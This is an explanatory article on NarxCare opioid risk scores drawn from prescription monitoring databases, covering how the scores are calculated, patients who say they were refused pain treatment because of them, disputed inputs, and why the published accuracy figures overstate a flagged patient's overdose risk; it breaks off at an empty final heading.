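# When a risk score outweighs the patient's word: opioid scoring and the case for contestability

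## Prescription monitoring, risk scores and the patients who dispute them

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. These are drugs, such as opioid painkillers, sedatives and stimulants, that the law restricts because people may misuse them. In more than 20 states, commercial software called NarxCare turns a patient's PDMP entries into three-digit scores, which doctors and pharmacists can see before they decide whether to supply an opioid. Some patients say that clinicians refused them pain treatment because of scores that misrepresented them. Their complaints raise the questions of how much a patient's own account should count against a score, and what patients should be able to do about a score they think is wrong.

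### The state databases

Prescription monitoring is much older than the opioid epidemic. *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department* dates the first state program to California in 1939. The early programs ran on paper and mainly supplied reports to law enforcement. California's doctors had to write prescriptions for certain narcotics on triplicate forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2018). Many doctors in such schemes never ordered the forms, so they could not prescribe the drugs even to patients who needed them. By 1990 electronic databases had made the information easier to share, and pharmacists and clinicians began to use it.

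The opioid epidemic turned prescription monitoring from a scattering of state schemes into a national practice. The painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in 1996, and by 2016 deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids were five times as high as in 1999. Most misused prescription drugs start with a doctor's prescription rather than a pharmacy burglary, so officials looked for the problem in prescribing records. From 2002 the federal government paid states to build prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs). A doctor who checked one could see whether a patient was already getting opioids from three other doctors ("doctor shopping") or taking a sedative that would be dangerous in combination. The Congressional Research Service also lists access to controlled drugs for legitimate medical use among the programs' explicit goals, since a doctor who can check a patient's history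 may prescribe with more confidence.

All 50 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories (Puerto Rico, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands) have a PDMP, for a total of 54, according to PDMP TTAC's *PDMP Policies and Capabilities 2024 Assessment Results*. State law determines which drugs are tracked, who must report them and who may see the records. Most states require reports from pharmacies and from practitioners who dispense drugs themselves, a group that can include vets. Some states give police, licensing boards or medical examiners access to the records, as well as clinicians. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48 of the programs require clinicians, pharmacists or both to check the database before they prescribe or dispense.

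It is unclear how much good the databases have done. The Congressional Research Service found evidence that they reduce doctor shopping and prescription drug abuse, but warned that they might also keep drugs from patients with a legitimate need. Some studies have found no effect on prescribing or overdoses, though many tested paper or fax systems that delivered a report days or weeks after the doctor asked for it. All of this evidence concerns the databases, so even if doctors prescribe more carefully when they can read a patient's history, we would still know little about whether a score calculated from that history is any good.

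### How a vendor's scores came to sit on top

The scores began in 2010, when James Huizenga, an emergency physician and software developer in Ohio, wrote an algorithm that used PDMP data to estimate how likely a patient was to be using prescription drugs properly. Kabella and colleagues traced the product's later history, partly through internal industry documents disclosed in opioid litigation. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy first owned the product, which was called NarxCheck before it became NarxCare. Its vendor, Appriss Health, is now called Bamboo Health. Federal spending on electronic health records after 2009 made it possible to build this kind of software into doctors' own systems. In 2017 Virginia's governor announced a $3.1 million grant from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, to connect NarxCare to those records.

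Kabella and colleagues argue that opioid manufacturers had a reason to like such tools, because scoring patients treats the problem as one of individual behaviour and draws attention away from how the companies marketed their drugs. That helps explain how NarxCare spread so quickly with so little independent testing. It doesn't show whether the scores are accurate, since a company with bad motives can still pay for a useful tool.

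NarxCare produces two kinds of score. A Narx Score ranks a patient's exposure to one class of drug against that of other patients in the state's PDMP, on a scale from 000 to 999. Each patient gets separate Narx Scores for opioids (which the software labels "narcotics"), sedatives and stimulants. The Overdose Risk Score (ORS) uses the same range but compares the patient's record with those of people who died of an unintentional overdose.

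Any prescriber or dispenser the state authorises can open NarxCare through a web portal, a hospital's health record or a pharmacy's software. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes a screen with the patient's name and details across the top and, below them, the scores, a graph with opioid prescriptions in red, and lists of prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies. Many health-record systems also show Narx Scores on their own, in the patient header or next to the vital signs, and the company encourages clinicians to look at them early in the visit. A doctor may therefore see a score before the patient has said anything, and without seeing the prescriptions that produced it.

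That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the company's own advice. Bamboo Health warns on its help pages that quite different prescription patterns can produce the same score, and that only the PDMP data can show which pattern produced it. The company also repeats, under nearly every feature in its manual, that clinicians should not use the information as the sole justification for giving or refusing a drug.

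Patients cannot access NarxCare, but they can ask the state for a copy of their PDMP data, which contains the prescriptions the software uses.

### How many states use it

Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* says that more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use NarxCare. Published figures are often far higher. Kabella and colleagues report that 52 of the 54 PDMPs use it, and *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* reports that it is in the health records of providers in over 45 states.

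The figures probably differ because Bamboo Health sells two separate products. One is the technology on which states run their PDMPs, which more than 40 states and territories buy. The other is NarxCare, and Bamboo Health points out that a state may have the PDMP technology without it. The figure of 52 probably comes from the company's own publicity. Bamboo Health's *Improve Behavioral and Physical Health Access and Outcomes for Governments* (2025) gives 52 as the number of states and territories that contract with it for access to PDMP information. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, also use the lower figure of over 20 states for NarxCare. The lower figure is the better one to rely on, although a count of states doesn't show how many clinicians look at the scores or how often a score changes what they do.

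### Kathryn and Elizabeth Amirault

The best-known complaint is Kathryn's, which the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in *Wired* in 2021 under the title "The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?" Kathryn had endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, and opioid tablets mostly controlled her severe abdominal pain. Pozzi (2023) retells her story in *Automated opioid risk scores*. When Kathryn went to hospital because of the pain, staff gave her opioids at first, but discharged her a couple of days later, still unwell, without explaining why. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her as well, because of a very high risk score that Kathryn had not known existed.

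Szalavitz reported that Kathryn eventually traced the score to controlled drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs, which the database listed under her name. The drugs really had been dispensed, so the entries misled only when a reader or a formula took them as a record of what Kathryn herself was taking.

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault told a nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne, Indiana, that she was in severe pain. She has avascular necrosis (bone damage from poor blood supply) and other painful conditions, and was waiting for a scan before a hip replacement. By her account in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, the nurse practitioner replied, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." Amirault had never heard of a Narx Score.

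UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* describes another patient, Adams, whose private doctor told her that an algorithm had marked her as a high overdose risk and that he could not prescribe for her.

All three accounts rest largely on what a patient told a reporter. The clinicians may have had further reasons for refusing, and a handful of cases can't show how common such refusals are. The general worry has firmer support from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which, according to KFF Health News, has acknowledged that PDMP information led some practices to dismiss patients and has warned that scores from proprietary algorithms could be biased.

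### What a patient can report, and what the database can confirm

"The patient's word" covers several kinds of statement in these disputes, and a prescription record bears on each of them differently.

A patient's most basic claim is that they are in pain, and nothing in a PDMP can confirm or refute it. A long run of opioid prescriptions shows at most that earlier doctors thought the pain worth treating.

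Patients also report which drugs they take. This comes closest to what a PDMP holds, but the database records dispensing, and Bamboo Health acknowledges that its reports contain nothing about how a patient is using a medication. A clinician can confirm that someone collected sixty tablets, and can catch a person who denies collecting them, but can't tell from the database whether the patient took them all or took anything else. Federal privacy rules generally keep drugs from federally assisted addiction treatment programs out of the database unless the patient consents, and street drugs never enter it. The Congressional Research Service notes that 53% of people who used prescription painkillers non-medically in 2016 got them from a friend or relative.

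A patient may also explain an odd record by saying that the pills were for their dogs, or that the five doctors all work at one clinic. The database can often help check such explanations if somebody looks past the score. NarxCare's prescription list lets a user bring up each prescriber's full name and address, so the user might well be able to identify a veterinary practice, and five doctors at one address would support the clinic explanation. The Bamboo Health manual describes an imaginary patient who saw 17 prescribers in a year and offers two innocent reasons. The clinic's staff may have changed, or the patient may have had such trouble getting care that he relied on emergency departments and urgent care. The addresses could support either reason, but they could not prove the second, because a dispensing record never includes why the patient went where he did.

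Finally, a patient may say what a refusal would do to her. Bev Schechtman, of the patient advocacy group the Doctor Patient Forum, told KFF Health News that some patients describe the choice as "suicide or the streets". Such a prediction deserves consideration because research links rapid dose changes to withdrawal, depression, anxiety and suicide. A PDMP cannot test the prediction beforehand and is a poor guide to whether it came true. If a patient loses her prescription and turns to street opioids, she adds no new entries and her old ones count for less as they age, so her Narx Score gradually falls even though she is in more danger.

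### Four things to dispute

A decision system is contestable if an affected person can learn of a result, challenge it with someone able to change it, and have errors corrected. The challenge doesn't have to succeed. A doctor who hears Amirault out, checks her record and still refuses has given her a chance to contest the result. Kathryn had no such chance because nobody told her there was a score. Amirault learned of hers only because a nurse practitioner happened to mention it.

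A patient who does know can object at four different points.

| Object of the challenge | What the patient is claiming | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The record is false, or attributes something to me that isn't mine | Kathryn's dogs' prescriptions appeared under her name |
| The score | The record is right, but the number calculated from it gives a false picture of me | Amirault says that illness, surgery and "different doctors" counted against her |
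| The decision | Whatever the number is, refusing me was wrong | Amirault was in severe pain and awaiting a hip replacement |
| The rule | Nobody should face refusal on this ground | A hospital or pharmacy might refuse opioids to everyone above a set score |

It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these is at issue. The nurse practitioner in Fort Wayne said "can't", which might have meant that the hospital had a rule or only that he was being cautious. Amirault would need a different argument, made to a different person, in each case. The kind of report matters too. An explanation about dogs bears on the data, while reports of pain and of what a refusal would cause bear on the decision and could be entirely true even if every entry in the database was correct.

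Success at one point doesn't carry over to the others. Taking the dogs' drugs off Kathryn's record should lower her score, but it would not oblige her gynaecologist to take her back. If the gynaecologist had taken her back instead, the entries would have stayed on her record for the next pharmacist to see. The power to correct problems is also divided. The state holds the data, Bamboo Health designs the score, a clinician makes the decision, and a hospital, pharmacy chain or government adopts the rule. Bamboo Health tells patients to report data errors to the state's PDMP administrator, and to take refusals to their own provider, the administrator or the state medical board. It names nobody for patients to contact if their data are correct but they dispute the score.

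## How the scores are calculated

Narx Scores and the Overdose Risk Score (ORS) draw on the same prescription record, but a Narx Score is a weighted average, while the ORS comes from a statistical model. The 2023 overview of NarxCare explains both calculations. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) gives the same account of Narx Scores but describes a newer version of the ORS.

### A Narx Score in five steps

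To produce the opioid score, the software first calculates five figures from a patient's record: the number of prescribers of controlled drugs, the number of pharmacies that supplied them, the total dose of opioids, the total dose of sedatives, and the number of days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. It measures opioids in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a unit that puts drugs of different strengths on a common scale. Sixty 10 mg tablets of morphine come to 600 MME, and the same weight of a stronger opioid comes to more. The software calculates each figure over the last 60 days, six months, year and two years, so a prescription from last week counts in all four periods, while one from 18 months ago counts only in the longest.

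The second step converts each count to a value from 0 to 99 by comparing it with the counts of other patients in the state. In Bamboo Health's example, three patients who received 160, 1,050 and 4,800 MME in 60 days get values of 20, 65 and 90. The values rise more slowly at higher doses, so the third patient received more than four times as much as the second but has a value only 25 points higher.

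The software then averages each measure's four values and combines the averages using fixed weights. Opioid dose has a weight of 3, overlaps have a weight of 2, and every other measure has a weight of 1. The software then appends the number of active opioid prescriptions as the last digit. The table below shows the company's example of a hypothetical patient, with each raw count followed by its converted value.

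| Measure | 60 days | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | Average | Weight | Average × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 6 → 85 | 9 → 76 | 15 → 84 | 15 → 64 | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 4 → 78 | 4 → 56 | 6 → 62 | 6 → 49 | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose (MME) | 1,640 → 74 | 5,408 → 87 | 7,358 → 88 | 7,364 → 87 | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
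| Overlapping days | 17 → 41 | 55 → 70 | 65 → 64 | 65 → 52 | 57 | 2 | 114 |

The last column adds up to 504 and the weights add up to 8. Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63. The last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions. This patient has two, so the score is 632.

The first two digits of that number are an average of percentiles, which isn't itself a percentile, although the manual calls it a percentile score. The 63 in 632 therefore doesn't mean that this patient has had more exposure than 63% of others. In the one state for which Bamboo Health gives figures, 78% of patients score 200 or less and only about 1% score 600 or more, so a score of 632 is extremely unusual. The last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions, so a patient with 639 has nine and a patient with 640 has none, even though 640 looks slightly worse.

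A score of 000 can mean either that the patient has never had a controlled drug or that the software lacked the data to calculate a score. A patient can also have an opioid score without ever having had an opioid. Bamboo Health's 2023 overview describes a woman who takes only sedatives for anxiety and scores 30 for opioids. The company counts sedatives this way to remind doctors that combining them with opioids is dangerous.

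### What a correction would change

Suppose that half of the example patient's averages for prescribers and pharmacies came from visits the database wrongly attributed to her. Halving those averages gives 38.5 and 30.5, so the sum becomes 38.5 + 30.5 + 252 + 0 + 114 = 435. Dividing by 8 gives about 54, and the score falls from 632 to 542. She would still be in the top 5% or so of patients. Even if both averages fell to zero, the first two digits would be about 46, because the dose and the overlaps would remain.

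This is a simplified test. Halving the averages isn't the same as halving the number of visits, because the conversion tables aren't proportional. Someone else's prescription also adds its dose and overlapping days to the patient's record, so removing the dogs' drugs from Kathryn's record would lower several of the measures at once.

The calculation better fits a patient who did receive the drugs but has an innocent explanation for the number of doctors. If the doctors all worked at one clinic, treating them as one prescriber would also reduce the overlaps, because NarxCare counts only overlaps between different prescribers. Removing all the overlaps as well would lower the first two digits of the score from 54 to about 40. The software cannot make that adjustment, even when the patient has a good explanation.

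The example also shows how two very different patients can get the same result. Opioid dose supplies 252 of the 504 points, and visits and overlaps supply the other 252. By the manual's sample tables, a patient with the same dose but one prescriber, one pharmacy and no overlaps would get about 35 as the first two digits of her score. A patient with all the original visits and overlaps but a very small dose, with an average converted value of 9, would also get 35. The first patient could have severe long-term pain and have followed every rule. Bamboo Health intends such patients to score between 200 and 500, but by its own figures about 85% of patients score below 300, so she would still stand out.

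A patient with a copy of her state record couldn't check her score by hand. The manual prints only samples of the conversion tables, and the sample for opioid dose doesn't match the manual's worked example. The table gives a value of 26 for anyone with 120 MME or more in two months, but the example gives 74 for 1,640 MME. The real tables also depend on other patients in the state, so if their doses fell and the company updated the tables, a patient's score could rise even if her own prescriptions hadn't changed.

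### The Overdose Risk Score

The ORS uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly several characteristics go with a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is death from an unintentional overdose. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

The x's are a patient's figures, such as total MME, and the b's are the weights. The p is the estimated chance that someone with those figures belongs to the group who died. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best separate the people who died from those who did not. *Overdose Risk Score*, a tutorial on Texas's PDMP site, explains that the developers scaled the result so that the risk of death roughly doubles with every 100 points. On that scale, a score of 600 would mean about eight times the risk of a score of 300.

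Bamboo Health trained the model on more than 5,000 people whose deaths autopsies had attributed to unintentional overdose, and about 500,000 patients who had used prescribed controlled drugs over the same period without dying of one. It matched the two groups by age and gender. All the data came from one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. The state was probably Ohio, because the Texas tutorial describes a study of Ohio deaths from 2014. About 94% of the people lived in urban areas.

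The developers chose the ratio of roughly 100 survivors per death. *How to Predict Overdose Death with PDMP Data and Advanced Analytics*, a slide presentation on the early model, calls the resulting 1% death rate artificial. The model's raw output is therefore not a patient's actual chance of dying, and the published accuracy figures require careful interpretation for the same reason.

The 2023 overview lists nine inputs and the company's current FAQ refers to ten because they describe different versions of the model. Bamboo Health had been working on the second version since 2021, and some users had it by September 2023. The company revised its manual that December to describe the new version. The percentages in the table are what Bamboo Health calls each input's "weighted relevance".

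| Earlier ORS | Newer ORS |
|---|---|
| Total MME in the last year (about 25–30%) | History of medication for opioid addiction (30.41%) |
| Pharmacies supplying opioids or sedatives, last two years | "High-risk" prescriptions in the last year (18.92%) |
| Total MME in the last two years | Male gender, as pharmacies most often report it (15.82%) |
| Prescriptions above 120 MME a day, last two years | Pharmacies supplying opioids or sedatives, last year (10.10%) |
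| Total sedative dose, last two years | Age (up to 6.28%, highest in middle age) |
| Prescribers of opioids or sedatives, last two years | Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions, last year (6.05%) |
| Sedative dose from a year or more ago (under 1%) | More than six opioid prescriptions in the last year (4.92%) |
| MME from a year or more ago (under 1%) | Overlapping opioids and benzodiazepines, last year (under 1%) |
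| Prescribers of opioids or sedatives, last 180 days (under 1%) | Days' supply of short-acting opioids, last year (under 1%) |
| | Pattern of chronic opioid use, which lowers the score (under 1%) |

The new version no longer counts prescribers, so seeing "different doctors" can raise a patient's ORS only indirectly. The number of prescribers still counts in full towards a Narx Score.

The new version gives a lot of weight to traits that patients can't change. The manual describes a 56-year-old man who filled one testosterone prescription in the last year and has an ORS of 320. His age and gender explain the score, so he has no error to report or behaviour to justify.

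It isn't clear where the weight for gender came from. The totals for the two versions are identical (5,247 deaths and 525,247 survivors), so Bamboo Health seems to have used the same people for both. If it matched the survivors to the dead by gender, men made up the same share of both groups, and the data could hardly show that men are more likely to die. A regression can still give gender some weight in matched data if men and women have different prescription histories. But that weight wouldn't measure men's higher rate of overdose death, which is the manual's reason for the weight. Either the weight came from somewhere else or the description of the matching is wrong.

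The same score also means different things in the two versions. About 86% of the people in the training data scored below 300 on the earlier ORS, but only 53% did on the newer one. A score of 320 was therefore unusually high in the first version but is fairly ordinary in the second. The newer display helps a little by marking a score as below average, average or above average.

### What the calculation leaves out

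Neither score uses the patient's diagnosis, the severity of the pain, the reason for seeing several doctors or anything else the patient might say. A patient with cancer and a patient with mild back pain get the same scores if their prescriptions, age and gender are the same. A patient can change the scores only by getting the state to change an entry in its records, or by waiting for old entries to count for less.

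Some of these omissions make a score too low. Bamboo Health acknowledges that mental illness, addiction, lung, liver and kidney disease, and earlier overdoses may all affect the risk of a fatal overdose, and that the ORS includes none of them. Ohio's database can show a clinician that a patient has survived an overdose, but according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's guide for prescribers, *OARRS Non-Fatal Drug Overdose Indicator*, this doesn't change the patient's ORS. The score also omits illegal drugs. In its 2023 overview, the company concedes that illegal drugs had become a much larger cause of death since it built the model, and that prescribed drugs had become less likely to be involved.

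Long, stable treatment does little to lower a patient's score. The company told Szalavitz for her *Wired* article that its algorithm "focuses on rapid changes" and gives less weight to people who have had several prescriptions at steady levels for a long time. However, none of the nine inputs in the 2023 list measures change directly. The newer version lowers the score for chronic use, but gives that factor its smallest category of weight.

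### Why treatment for addiction can raise the score

Buprenorphine and methadone, two of the main drugs for treating opioid addiction, are themselves opioids. In the earlier ORS they counted towards MME, which was used in four of the nine inputs, including the one with the most weight. Bamboo Health warned that some forms of buprenorphine have high MME values and could have a "meaningful impact" on the result. A patient could therefore get a higher overdose score by starting treatment for the addiction that put her at risk.

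This became more important as treatment spread. Among the people who died, 7% of those in the 2013–2016 training data had used addiction medication, compared with 23% in a second dataset, from another state, covering 2017–2023. The figures show that a formula from a time when such treatment was rare was now scoring many more people who had received it. They don't show that the drugs killed anyone or failed to protect them, because they cover only people who died, and many more patients were taking the drugs by the later period.

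The newer version explicitly counts a history of addiction medication, which is its heaviest input at about 30%. Buprenorphine counts again under the second input as a "high-risk" prescription, even if a doctor prescribed it for pain. The manual marks only the tenth input as lowering the score, so the others presumably raise it.

There is a statistical case for counting addiction medication toward a higher score. People who take it have usually had an opioid addiction, and as a group they are more likely to die of an overdose than most patients in a PDMP. A model that scores patients only on their resemblance to people who died will therefore rate them as higher risk. But the medication also reduces that risk. If someone who has been buying fentanyl on the street starts buprenorphine, her score goes up just as her risk should be coming down. The study that the manual cites for this input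 examined what happened after patients *stopped* long-term buprenorphine treatment, yet the display shows "yes" for anyone who has had addiction medication in the past year, including people still taking it. Patients have reported pharmacies refusing to fill prescriptions for these drugs because of a high score, which is an especially harmful use of the score.

### The dispute over criminal records, trauma, distance and cash

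Critics have often described a much more intrusive calculation. In *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), the law professor Jennifer Oliva wrote that NarxCare's algorithms use a patient's criminal history, sexual trauma history, distance travelled for care and method of payment. She argued that these inputs would raise the scores of Black patients, women, rural patients and people without insurance. Others repeated the claim, and *Can Not Compute*, an article in a local newspaper, the Torrington Telegram, stated as fact that NarxCare draws on criminal records and sexual abuse history.

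Bamboo Health now denies nearly all of this. The company states in its FAQ that no part of NarxCare "has ever contained" criminal history, medical claims, sexual assault history or health-record data. It also says, but only in the present tense, that NarxCare's analytics do not include payment method. The FAQ doesn't mention distance, but the company told *Wired* in 2021 that it did not take distance into account.

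Oliva's evidence varies by input and is weakest for sexual trauma. For her claim about criminal and trauma history, she cites an article and a presentation on what states put in their databases. As she describes them, they show that several states added criminal justice information and, in some cases, child welfare records. That doesn't show that the scores used any of it, and neither description mentions sexual trauma. The idea that the scores used sexual trauma may have come from the Opioid Risk Tool, a separate questionnaire from 2005 that asked about sexual abuse and raised the score for it only in women.

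She had better grounds for the claim about criminal records, because the company's own publicity suggested it. *Wired* found promotional material stating that the predictive model "may include" medical claims, health records, ambulance data and criminal justice data. NarxCare's home page also described searching medical records for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. When Szalavitz asked, the company said the ORS was built to accept outside data, but that "no states have chosen to do so". If that's right, the advertising presented an optional feature as if it were already in use.

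For distance, Oliva relied on a 2018 company blog post. According to the passage quoted in *Wired*, the developers "might" give the model data on distances between doctor, pharmacist and home. This is good evidence that they had considered using distance data, but not that they did so.

The claim about payment is based partly on the 2017 version of the slides about the early model. Oliva reports that they listed cash payment as one of four warning signs strongly associated with overdose death and described scores rising when patients paid in cash. The slides also mention "literature defined red flags" in connection with the model's inputs, so the developers may well have tested payment method. But payment method isn't among the nine inputs Bamboo Health listed in 2023 or the ten it listed in 2024.

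The documents therefore support the company's account of the versions it has described since September 2023. Neither list of ORS inputs includes any of the four disputed items, and neither does the Narx Score formula. The evidence about earlier versions is less clear because it consists largely of the company's earlier advertising and its later denials, which conflict. Outsiders can't inspect the proprietary code. Some of the misinformation that Bamboo Health complains about in its FAQ began with its own marketing.

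Oliva's criticism of the inputs that NarxCare certainly uses is stronger. Patients change prescribers and pharmacies when they move, a doctor retires or a local pharmacy closes, and the Narx Score counts these changes the same way as doctor shopping. A patient's prescriber count also goes up if a doctor drops her because of her score and she finds two others who will prescribe. In the manual's sample table, going from one prescriber to three within two months raises the converted value from 19 to 51.

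## What the published accuracy figures mean for one patient

Bamboo Health's 2023 overview gives the ORS a precision of 75%. In an ordinary group of patients, at most one in several hundred of those flagged by the score will die of an overdose, and the company's own figures are almost enough to work this out. A doctor who came across the 75% figure might well conclude that three in four flagged patients will die this way.

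### Where the 75% comes from

The overview reports four measures of accuracy, both for the data the company trained the model on and for later data from another state.

| Measure | Meaning | Training data, 2013–2016 | Another state, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the people who died whom the score flagged | 57% | 63% |
| Specificity | Share of the survivors whom the score left unflagged | 81% | 41% |
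| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who died | 75% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged people who survived | 66% | 53% |

The negative predictive value of 66% in the bottom row is odd. Taken literally, it means that a third of the patients with reassuring scores died, and no group of clinic patients has a death rate anywhere near that.

The explanation is that precision and negative predictive value depend on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the group being scored. If b is the base rate, then

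PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the group who die and are flagged. The denominator adds the survivors whom the score flags by mistake. If half the group died, b is 0.5 and cancels out, which leaves 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.19), or 75%. The later data give 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.59), or 52%. Both match the published precision, and the two negative predictive values also match to within a percentage point. A base rate far from one half would not produce these numbers.

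Bamboo Health probably calculated its precision on a sample in which half the people had died, and published the result without an explanation. This is an inference from its figures, because it doesn't mention such a sample and its own tables contain 80 to 100 survivors for every death. But developers often discard most of the larger group, or duplicate the smaller one, to train a model on equal numbers. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gives an example of how this distorts accuracy. A model that classifies everyone as low risk is right 50% of the time in a balanced sample, but 99% of the time if only 1% of people have the outcome. The overview also confusingly gives "true positive rate" as another name for precision, when that term normally means sensitivity.

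If one patient in 100 dies, roughly the proportion in the training data, the formula gives a precision of about 2.9%. If one in 1,000 dies, the precision is 0.3%. In a group of 100,000 patients of whom 100 will die, the score flags 57 of those 100, but it also flags 19% of the other 99,900, or about 18,980 people. A flagged patient is therefore one of roughly 19,040 people, 57 of whom will die. To reach a true precision of 75% in this group while still catching 57% of the deaths, the model would need a specificity of about 99.98%.

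The score performed worse in the later data. It flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who survived, so a flag hardly distinguished the two groups. In a sample where half the people died, 52% of the people the ORS flagged had died, compared with the 50% expected if people were flagged by coin toss.

The overview also doesn't state how high a score had to be to count as a flag, but the company's table of scores suggests a cut-off in the 200s for the training data. The reported sensitivity was 57%, and in the table a cut-off of 300 would have caught 47% of the deaths and a cut-off of 200 would have caught 79%. For the later data, the cut-off must have been below 200, assuming that the table and the accuracy figures describe the same people. Few clinicians would call a score of 250 alarming, so the headline figures describe a flag that few would use. A doctor whose patient scores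 650 needs figures for a higher cut-off.

### How rare overdose deaths are

Two studies provide real base rates for PDMP patients. *Development and validation of an overdose risk prediction tool* (Gellad, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers Pennsylvania residents who collected a controlled drug between 2018 and 2021. Of the roughly 3 million people in the groups used to build and test the model, 0.12% died of an overdose within six months. In another group of 2.2 million, 0.04% did.

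Henry, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of 30-day prescribed opioid dose trajectory on fatal overdose risk*, counted 797 opioid overdose deaths among 5,326,392 Californians who filled an opioid prescription between March and December 2013. That is about one in 6,700. The researchers followed people for at most ten months, counted only deaths involving opioids, and studied a year before illicit fentanyl was common in California, so a lower rate than Pennsylvania's is unsurprising.

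| Group | Share who died | Precision using the training-data figures | Precision using the later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sample | 50% | 75% | 52% |
| Roughly the training data | 1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pennsylvania, building and testing groups, six months | 0.12% | 0.36% | 0.13% |
| Pennsylvania, further group, six months | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| California, up to ten months | 0.015% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

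The rest of this section uses a round figure of one death per 1,000 patients. This is close to the higher Pennsylvania rate and well above the others, so it somewhat favors the score. The rate would be higher over a longer period, but Bamboo Health's overview doesn't state whether the ORS concerns death within a month, a year or a lifetime.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to another, which may not be true. Because of the matching by gender, about two thirds of the survivors in the training data were men, and their prescription records may have differed from those of PDMP patients in general. This could shift the results somewhat, but could not plausibly turn 0.3% into 75%.

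### What a very high score adds

Bamboo Health's table shows how many people died and how many survived in each band of scores. Those counts can be used to estimate the risk in each band if one patient in 1,000 dies. The estimate keeps the spread of scores the same among those who died and among those who survived, and changes only the proportion of deaths. The company rounded the counts for the later data.

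| ORS | Training data: deaths / survivors | Estimated risk | Later data: deaths / survivors | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1,108 / 193,636 | 0.06% | 210 / 21,000 | 0.08% |
| 200–299 | 1,669 / 258,183 | 0.06% | 90 / 6,000 | 0.12% |
| 300–399 | 938 / 47,698 | 0.20% | 45 / 2,900 | 0.12% |
| 400–499 | 702 / 16,357 | 0.43% | 20 / 1,300 | 0.12% |
| 500–599 | 438 / 6,200 | 0.70% | 22 / 500 | 0.35% |
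| 600–999 | 392 / 3,173 | 1.2% | 13 / 300 | 0.35% |

In the training data, 392 people who scored 600 or more died and 3,173 survived, a death rate of 11%. The developers chose how many survivors to include, so 11% is not an individual patient's risk. If the data are reweighted so that deaths make up one in 1,000 people, the risk for those who score 600 or more is about 1.2%, or one in 82.

The company publishes odds ratios instead of risks, and the ratios look far more alarming. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The published ratio is 29.3 for scores of 800 and above compared with scores below 200, but it doesn't show how common the outcome is in either group. If about one person in 1,750 dies in the lowest band, multiplying the odds by 29 brings the risk in the 800s and 900s to about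 one in 60. People with those scores are at much greater risk than average, but more than 98% of them will survive.

A 1.2% risk of dying, or one chance in 82, is a good reason for a doctor to ask more questions and to offer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. It is a much weaker reason to refuse treatment, because refusing everyone in that band would turn away 81 people who were going to survive for each one who was not. The figures also do not show that refusing treatment would have saved that one person.

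The later data weaken even this case. The estimated risk for scores of 600 and above falls to about 0.35%, and a score of 450 carries almost the same risk as a score of 250. Risk was meant to double with every 100 points, which would have made it eight times as high in the 500s as in the 200s, but it only tripled. Bamboo Health cautions that the later dataset is small, and the estimate for the top band is based on only 13 deaths. The company blames part of the decline on illegal opioids and the spread of addiction medication. Both explanations are plausible, but clinicians have been using the score under those same conditions.

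All these figures are for the earlier version of the ORS. The company reported in 2023 that tests had confirmed "increased performance" for the newer version. A better model would raise the estimates in the table, but the base rate would still limit them.

### The people who died with low scores

A low score is less reassuring than a clinician might expect. In the training data, 2,777 of the 5,247 people who died, or 53%, had scores below 300. In the later data, about 300 of 400 did. Each patient scoring below 300 had a small risk of dying, but there were so many of these patients that they accounted for most of the deaths.

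Many other people who die of overdoses have no recent prescriptions to score. Hayden, Murzynski and colleagues linked 28,053 overdose deaths in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2022 to the state's PDMP in *Controlled Substance Prescribing Patterns Among Fatal Overdose Decedents*. About 53% of the people who died had collected a controlled drug in the previous three years. The true share was probably a little higher because the database covered fewer kinds of drug before July 2016, but even among those who died in 2022 it was only 56%.

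This matters for the argument that clinics must accept some wrongful refusals to prevent deaths. Refusing opioids to everyone who scored 600 or more would have affected about 7% of the people who died in the training data and 3% of those who died in the later data. A lower cut-off would include more of them, but the number of survivors refused opioids would rise much faster. Lowering it from 600 to 300 in the training data adds 2,078 people who died and 70,255 who did not.

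### An attempt to rebuild the model

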